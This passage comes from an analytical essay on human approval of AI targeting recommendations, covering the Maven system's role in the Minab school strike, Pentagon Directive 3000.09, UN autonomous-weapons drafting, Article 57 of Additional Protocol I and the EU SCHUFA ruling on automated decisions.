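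In the Guardian's reporting, a senior military source also said that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in an area and showed the result as green, yellow or red, "like a traffic signal". The colour represents an estimate, but it can also suggest permission to strike, because drivers read green as permission to go. An officer who sees green may approve a strike without asking how old the estimate is or how many civilians may remain according to it.

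### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the software's role is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

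The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still classed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. By 2018 the school had a soccer pitch, with play markings on the ground. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database.

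US Central Command, which carried out the attack, used the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and supports work from choosing targets to directing operations. The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff once needed hours to prepare such lists and compare them with an operation's aims, but before this attack much of that work took several minutes in Maven.

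The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. These staff were relying on the absence of a warning as well as on a recommendation, and the experiments with aircraft pictures could not measure the first kind of reliance.

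This is close to the failure that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven feared, in which a system's makers know its limits but its users overestimate it. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often make working assumptions that differ from the contract. Another person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has added functions since the strike that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors they miss or how often they flag a sound target. Frequent false alarms could lead staff to dismiss the flags.

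The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, this leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the number of seconds in a day divided by 1,000, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Planners had chosen many of the first day's targets before it began, and several teams can work in parallel. If twenty teams shared the work evenly, each would have nearly 29 minutes per target. The essay makes a better point about the "triage trap", in which software that sorts options determines which ones a commander sees. A commander may study a recommended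 list carefully without learning what the software ranked below it, or why.

| Claim about Minab | Basis |
|---|---|
| The site entered Maven with an outdated classification | Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation |
| It emerged from Maven as a recommended first-day target | The same officials |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale data | The same officials |
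| Reviewers had about 86 seconds for each target | Inference from the number of strikes |
| Maven's ranking hid better options from commanders | Possible, but nobody has published evidence for this strike |
| An AI system decided on its own to attack the school | No published finding supports this |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus was giving his opinion, not reporting a finding. Neither statement covers what the person who approved the strike knew about the building.

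A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that the school was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the nearby compound explained the damage, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The weapon therefore hit the target someone had set for it, and the error came earlier. The mission found that US forces knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. The US government rejected the report.

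The mission's account differs from Bloomberg's on the information behind the choice of target. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's officials described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both could be true, but they suggest different decisions. If planners were pursuing a particular person, someone had a specific reason to choose this building, and Maven's ranking may have mattered less. If they were working through a list of Revolutionary Guard facilities, the ranking may have largely determined the choice.

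In March, House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter, quoted by Common Dreams, asking whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. According to the officials' account, the false identification came from the intelligence database and the recommendation came from Maven, which suggests that the answer to the first question is partly yes. On the second, the UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

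Congress returned to the subject on 16 September, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none represented Central Command or Palantir. They spoke a day before the UN mission published its report and several days before Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation appeared. They made a serious argument about military AI in general, but no finding about what happened at Minab.

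The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its report on the Iran school strike, but officials intend to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress are considering provisions to force its release.

For now, the case gives only partial support to the view that a computer in effect decides. If staff had ranked the targets by hand, the database would still have listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and they might have chosen it too. American forces made a comparable error in Kabul in August 2021, when a drone strike based on a misidentification killed ten civilians. Maven may have changed how high the site ranked, how long anyone looked at it and whether they thought the checking was already done.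 Many people handled the target before it reached the launch crew. In the usual procedure, they include analysts, lawyers and commanders. Each approval added less as more of these people assumed that Maven or a colleague had checked the classification.

### The refusals nobody counted

We can learn very little from these cases about how often operators refuse the machine, which we would need to know to tell whether they usually follow it. We know about three of the cases because people died, and about Petrov's because he talked about it years later. Even he left a poor record at the time. He told interviewers that his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm, and that he had told them his hands were full.

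Counting only mistaken strikes can make two very different forces look alike. In this invented example, each force receives some wrong prompts over a year.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompts | 10 | 500 |
| Wrong prompts refused | 5 | 495 |
| Mistaken strikes | 5 | 5 |
| Share of wrong prompts refused | 50% | 99% |

Reporters would find five disasters in each force, even though the people in Force B are far better at catching errors. Force B's software is much worse, or its people use it much more. The same figures are missing for real operations. More than 1,000 targets came under attack on the first day in Iran, but the published accounts do not give how many recommendations staff rejected.

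The closest thing to a refusal rate comes from Israel. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that in the war of May 2021 the unit using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day and that the air force attacked half of them. The air force may have run out of aircraft or time, or left some targets for later, so people did not necessarily refuse the other half. An American review of that war, by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, found that the Gospel had data on what counted as a target but not on what did not, because the army had discarded intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Keeping it would have helped the software learn what to leave out and helped an investigator judge the analysts.

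Even if a military logged every prompt and every response, it would have trouble judging whether the refusals were correct. After a strike, someone can examine the site and may discover that it was a school. When an analyst rejects a target, there is often no reason to investigate it later, so nobody learns whether the refusal spared civilians or let a real threat go.

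## What the law counts as a human decision

When a computer recommends a shot, lawyers and officials usually have to classify it without knowing how readily the operator would have refused. Most of their rules depend instead on whether a person selected the target, intervened before the weapon fired, or verified what it was firing at. An operator who fires on a recommendation may well have done the first two without the third.

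### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out US policy. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. That revision was still in force in spring 2026, and the defense secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of changing it. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

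When a program recommends a shot and an operator approves it, how the shot is classified depends on the word "select". The Phalanx program selects in the sense that it picks one radar track out of many. But the 2012 directive defined target selection as determining that a target is to be engaged, and in manual mode nobody has determined that until the operator agrees. The directive also lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Under these definitions, a sailor who accepts the only target the program offers has selected it.

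Under this classification, the sailor has selected the target whether he studied the thermal picture first or pressed the button at once. The physicist Mark Gubrud objected in 2015 that the semi-autonomous category was too broad, because it could include weapons that find and identify targets largely by themselves.

A separate requirement in the directive covers the quality of the decision. Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. They must decide with appropriate care and follow the law of war and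 the rules of engagement.

Horowitz points out that the directive's drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop." By contrast, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. For other weapons, US policy requires no more human judgment than Horowitz finds in Phalanx's automatic mode, so a ship that keeps Phalanx in manual mode has more human involvement than the directive requires. The directive is therefore a poor guide to whether the operator's button press is a real decision, since US policy does not require it to be one.

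Some of the directive's other requirements would help an operator decide. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and training must cover what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. An operator would easily understand a bare "recommend fire" but would find it much harder to understand the reasons for it, which they would need to know to catch a mistake.

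The classification also matters because some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Horowitz notes that weapons defending ships and bases are exempt, so Phalanx does not need these reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, unless they have a mode designed to work autonomously. A developer could therefore avoid both reviews by requiring an operator to approve every shot, even if operators then approved everything.

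### A definition that turns on intervention

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts drafted "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The group worked by consensus, so any party to the treaty could block a text.

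In September 2025, the experts' working draft defined the weapons it covered as systems that can "select and engage a target, without intervention by a human user", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Delegations argued about adding a third function, identifying the target. By 18 December, the draft, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". If a weapon has to perform all three tasks, the added verb narrows the category, because it excludes weapons that depend on a person to identify the target.

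Pressing "approve" counts as intervention under the ordinary meaning of the December wording, because engaging the target is one of the three tasks and a gun that needs approval to fire cannot complete that task alone. Intervening could reasonably be read more narrowly, as being ready to change what happens, in which case an operator who approves everything only takes part in the sequence. That reading would be hard to apply, because officials would have to know how a weapon's crews behave before they could classify it.

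The December draft addressed passive approval by calling on states to prevent automation bias as far as possible and to provide understandable interfaces, but these measures applied only to weapons that met the definition. A weapon that always waits for approval would not meet it, so the measures would not cover the weapons that rely most on an operator's approval.

The wording kept changing. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text in June 2026, a draft report in July and a revised one on 3 September. In a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomes the addition of "with lethal force" to the description. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that the group understood "is capable of" to apply to the whole description, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is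 not an official record. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

On this reading, Phalanx meets the description even in manual mode, because it can do everything by itself in automatic mode. The gun still qualifies if it is capable of lethal force, even though it mostly fires at missiles with nobody aboard.

| | US directive | UN description, as the Chair read it |
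|---|---|---|
| A gun that can fire only after an operator approves | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if approval counts as intervention |
| Phalanx in manual mode | The operator selects the target, but the gun also has an autonomous mode | Inside, because of what the gun can do |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review as a ship's defence | Inside |

The first two rows could describe the same shot, with the same program, indication and operator. The legal category would still differ because one gun has an extra mode.

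The Chair also explained how narrowly people can define a weapon's targets before the choice of target counts as theirs. If they only define a class of targets and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system still fits the description. He distinguished this from cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a similar contrast between missiles fired at a known line of tanks and a missile that searches an area. A captain who tells Phalanx to fire at anything fast and low has defined a class of targets without choosing a specific one.

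The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's description of the weapons, its affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law. Human Rights Watch also regrets that the United States, Russia and others weakened the text. The final version omits references to weapon design, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

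The loss of explainability matters for advised shots because an operator has little basis for rejecting a recommendation if nobody can explain how the program arrived at it. The report keeps a weaker requirement. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair says he changed a provision about understanding these weapons because understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would require only that they can be understood. A state would not breach such a provision merely because an operator never learned how the program works, as long as he could have learned it.

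### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September, the Chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Delegations argued at length about this small change in wording because it affects whether a person has to control the weapon while it operates. Their statements are in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

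Israel supported the change. It said that some would read the single concept "human judgment and control" to mean ongoing human control over the system. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate it. Greece and Canada preferred the older wording but could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

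Singapore objected to a different proposal, that people should be able to give effect to their judgment throughout the system's operation. Its example was air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a person would be unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. Bode and Watts say almost the same about air defence crews, but they conclude that human control over these weapons has become meaningless, while Singapore concludes that a treaty text should not demand such control.

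The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, took a position between these. It said that the law does not necessarily require people to control a weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in a specific attack, which they can do by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. These are less likely to turn out to be civilian than things that are targets only because of how they are used. The proposal would therefore let Phalanx fire by itself at an incoming missile, but not at a fishing boat packed with explosives, which is military only by use.

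None of these positions requires a person to approve each shot. Bangladesh came closest to addressing nominal approval. It warned that a reference to direct or indirect control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and wanted judgment to remain meaningful in the circumstances in which force is applied. This would count against an operator who approves everything, but Bangladesh was commenting on the duties of those who use autonomous weapons, not proposing to treat a weapon as autonomous because its operator's approval was only nominal.

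Other governments set limits on what the agreed wording could mean. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript of a preparatory meeting). On these terms, a state could accept the wording and keep its existing practice.

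British policy shows how the emphasis can move away from the operator. In 2014, the Ministry of Defence assured Parliament that a human authorised every release of weapons. By 2022, its policy on artificial intelligence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2023, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. It suggested one definition for fully autonomous systems and another for partially autonomous ones, in which machines perform some of the critical functions. Phalanx in manual mode would fit the second definition, which covers a middle category that the UN description lacks. The government declined to adopt a definition.

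At the UN in September 2026, the British delegation argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need, and that focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life could miss other important controls. They have a good case, since safe corridors or tighter criteria might have prevented both Patriot shootdowns. But under this approach, Parliament would learn less about the moment of firing from a British assurance of human judgment than it did from the 2014 assurance.

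### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were among the Convention's 128 parties. The decision fell to the Convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. The conference gave the governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The instrument could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

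The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

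The new mandate leaves open how to treat an operator's approval. The December draft allowed for later changes to its description of autonomous weapons, including the exclusion of certain types of system. Drafters could still exclude defensive guns or specify what an operator must be able to do before approval counts as intervention. Until they agree, states have to apply the law that already governs attacks.

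### Who has to verify the target

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Anyone carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Protocol counts defensive violence as an attack, so a ship that fires at an aircraft in self-defense is attacking it.

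The phrase "plan or decide upon" is plural and does not single out one decision-maker. States have disagreed about how far down the ranks it applies. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that these duties bound only commanders at battalion level and above, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005. Britain understands the duty to cancel an attack to fall on people who have the authority and practical possibility to do so. An operator in manual mode can cancel an attack in practice, since the gun will not fire without him, and he has the authority to cancel it unless his orders oblige him to fire.

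Article 57 applies less neatly to Phalanx than to an air strike. Its detailed duties mainly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions", which lawyers usually consider slightly less demanding than a duty to do everything feasible. However, the San Remo Manual, an influential but non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare from 1994, places the duty to gather information on those who "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack. Under that wording, the operator has this duty whether or not he decided on the attack. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, although many states regard the core of the verification rule as customary law that binds everyone.

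An operator who reads only the prompt can argue that he has done his share of the verification. People verify targets with instruments, and nobody expects an officer to distrust a tested rangefinder. Verification can also be shared, as it is in an artillery crew. The navy checked the program before it installed the gun, the captain checked that the area suited the mode, and the operator read the result. "Feasible" also depends on the time available, since the law does not require the impossible. Against the faster missile in the earlier example, the operator had about three tenths of a second to check.

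The opposing argument is that to "verify" a claim means to test it against something else, and the recommendation is itself the claim that needs testing. A rangefinder supplies a distance that a person uses to judge what the object is, whereas the Phalanx program makes that judgment, which Article 57 requires of people. The UN's December draft likewise stated that the law of armed conflict imposes its obligations on states, parties and individuals, "not on machines". If the operator adds nothing to the program's conclusion and nobody else has looked at the target, no person has verified that this particular object is military.

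The second argument is stronger whenever the operator has another source to consult. An operator with four seconds and a thermal camera beside the indication can feasibly glance at the picture, and one who does not look has failed to take an available precaution. The Patriot operator who did not examine track data that identified Lieutenant White's jet as friendly would be a clear example if the jet had been civilian. The UN mission's finding on the school at Minab is similar, because planners had satellite images and the time to check them.

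The first argument is better for the missile at Mach 2, though it moves the duty to other people. If the operator cannot check anything, the people who set the program's criteria, tested it and decided where and when to turn it on must do the verification. The criteria are then part of the precautions. When the RAF board criticised Patriot's criteria as too broad, it was criticising a kind of verification that people had done badly long before the crew saw a symbol.

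So the existing law requires least of the operator where the process is most automated. It still counts an unthinking approval as a decision. An operator who could have checked but did not has still taken part in an attack, and has done so without proper precautions. Failing to verify is a breach by the person who decided, so a finding of breach assumes that a human made a decision.

### A credit score as a decision

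European data protection law takes nearly the opposite approach. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee routinely approve the computer's output without any real influence on the result. Human oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UN drafts contain no comparable test for an operator's approval.

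The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned a woman down after a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the result. SCHUFA gave her general information but withheld the details of its method as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

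The Court found that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if the calculation did not count as a decision, there would be a gap in people's protection. The agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the score worked.

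A score can be a decision by the agency even though someone else acts on it later, and the Court did not say that the lender had made no decision. One refusal can therefore involve two decisions. By the same reasoning, a program's recommendation to fire a weapon would be a decision in its own right if operators nearly always followed it. The operator would still have fired, but the people responsible for the program could no longer say that they had only provided information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise the same worry about weapons, that the people who understand the machine are different from those who answer for its use.

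The test is less suitable for measuring whether an operator thinks. A rule based only on how often a shot followed a prompt would treat the invented Operators B and C almost alike, although B stopped far more of the wrong shots. The Court was concerned with whether the applicant could get an explanation and challenge the result, not with how carefully a bank clerk had considered her file, so it had no reason to separate such cases. It also set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

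None of this binds a navy in combat. The regulation does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. It also protects people through their personal data, and a radar track of a missile contains none. Its remedies work only if someone can ask for a human to reconsider, which the crew of a misidentified aircraft cannot do. A court applying the law of armed conflict would need its own reasons to treat a recommendation as a decision. Article 57 already places duties on people who "plan" an attack, which might help if "plan" covers deciding in advance what a program will recommend.
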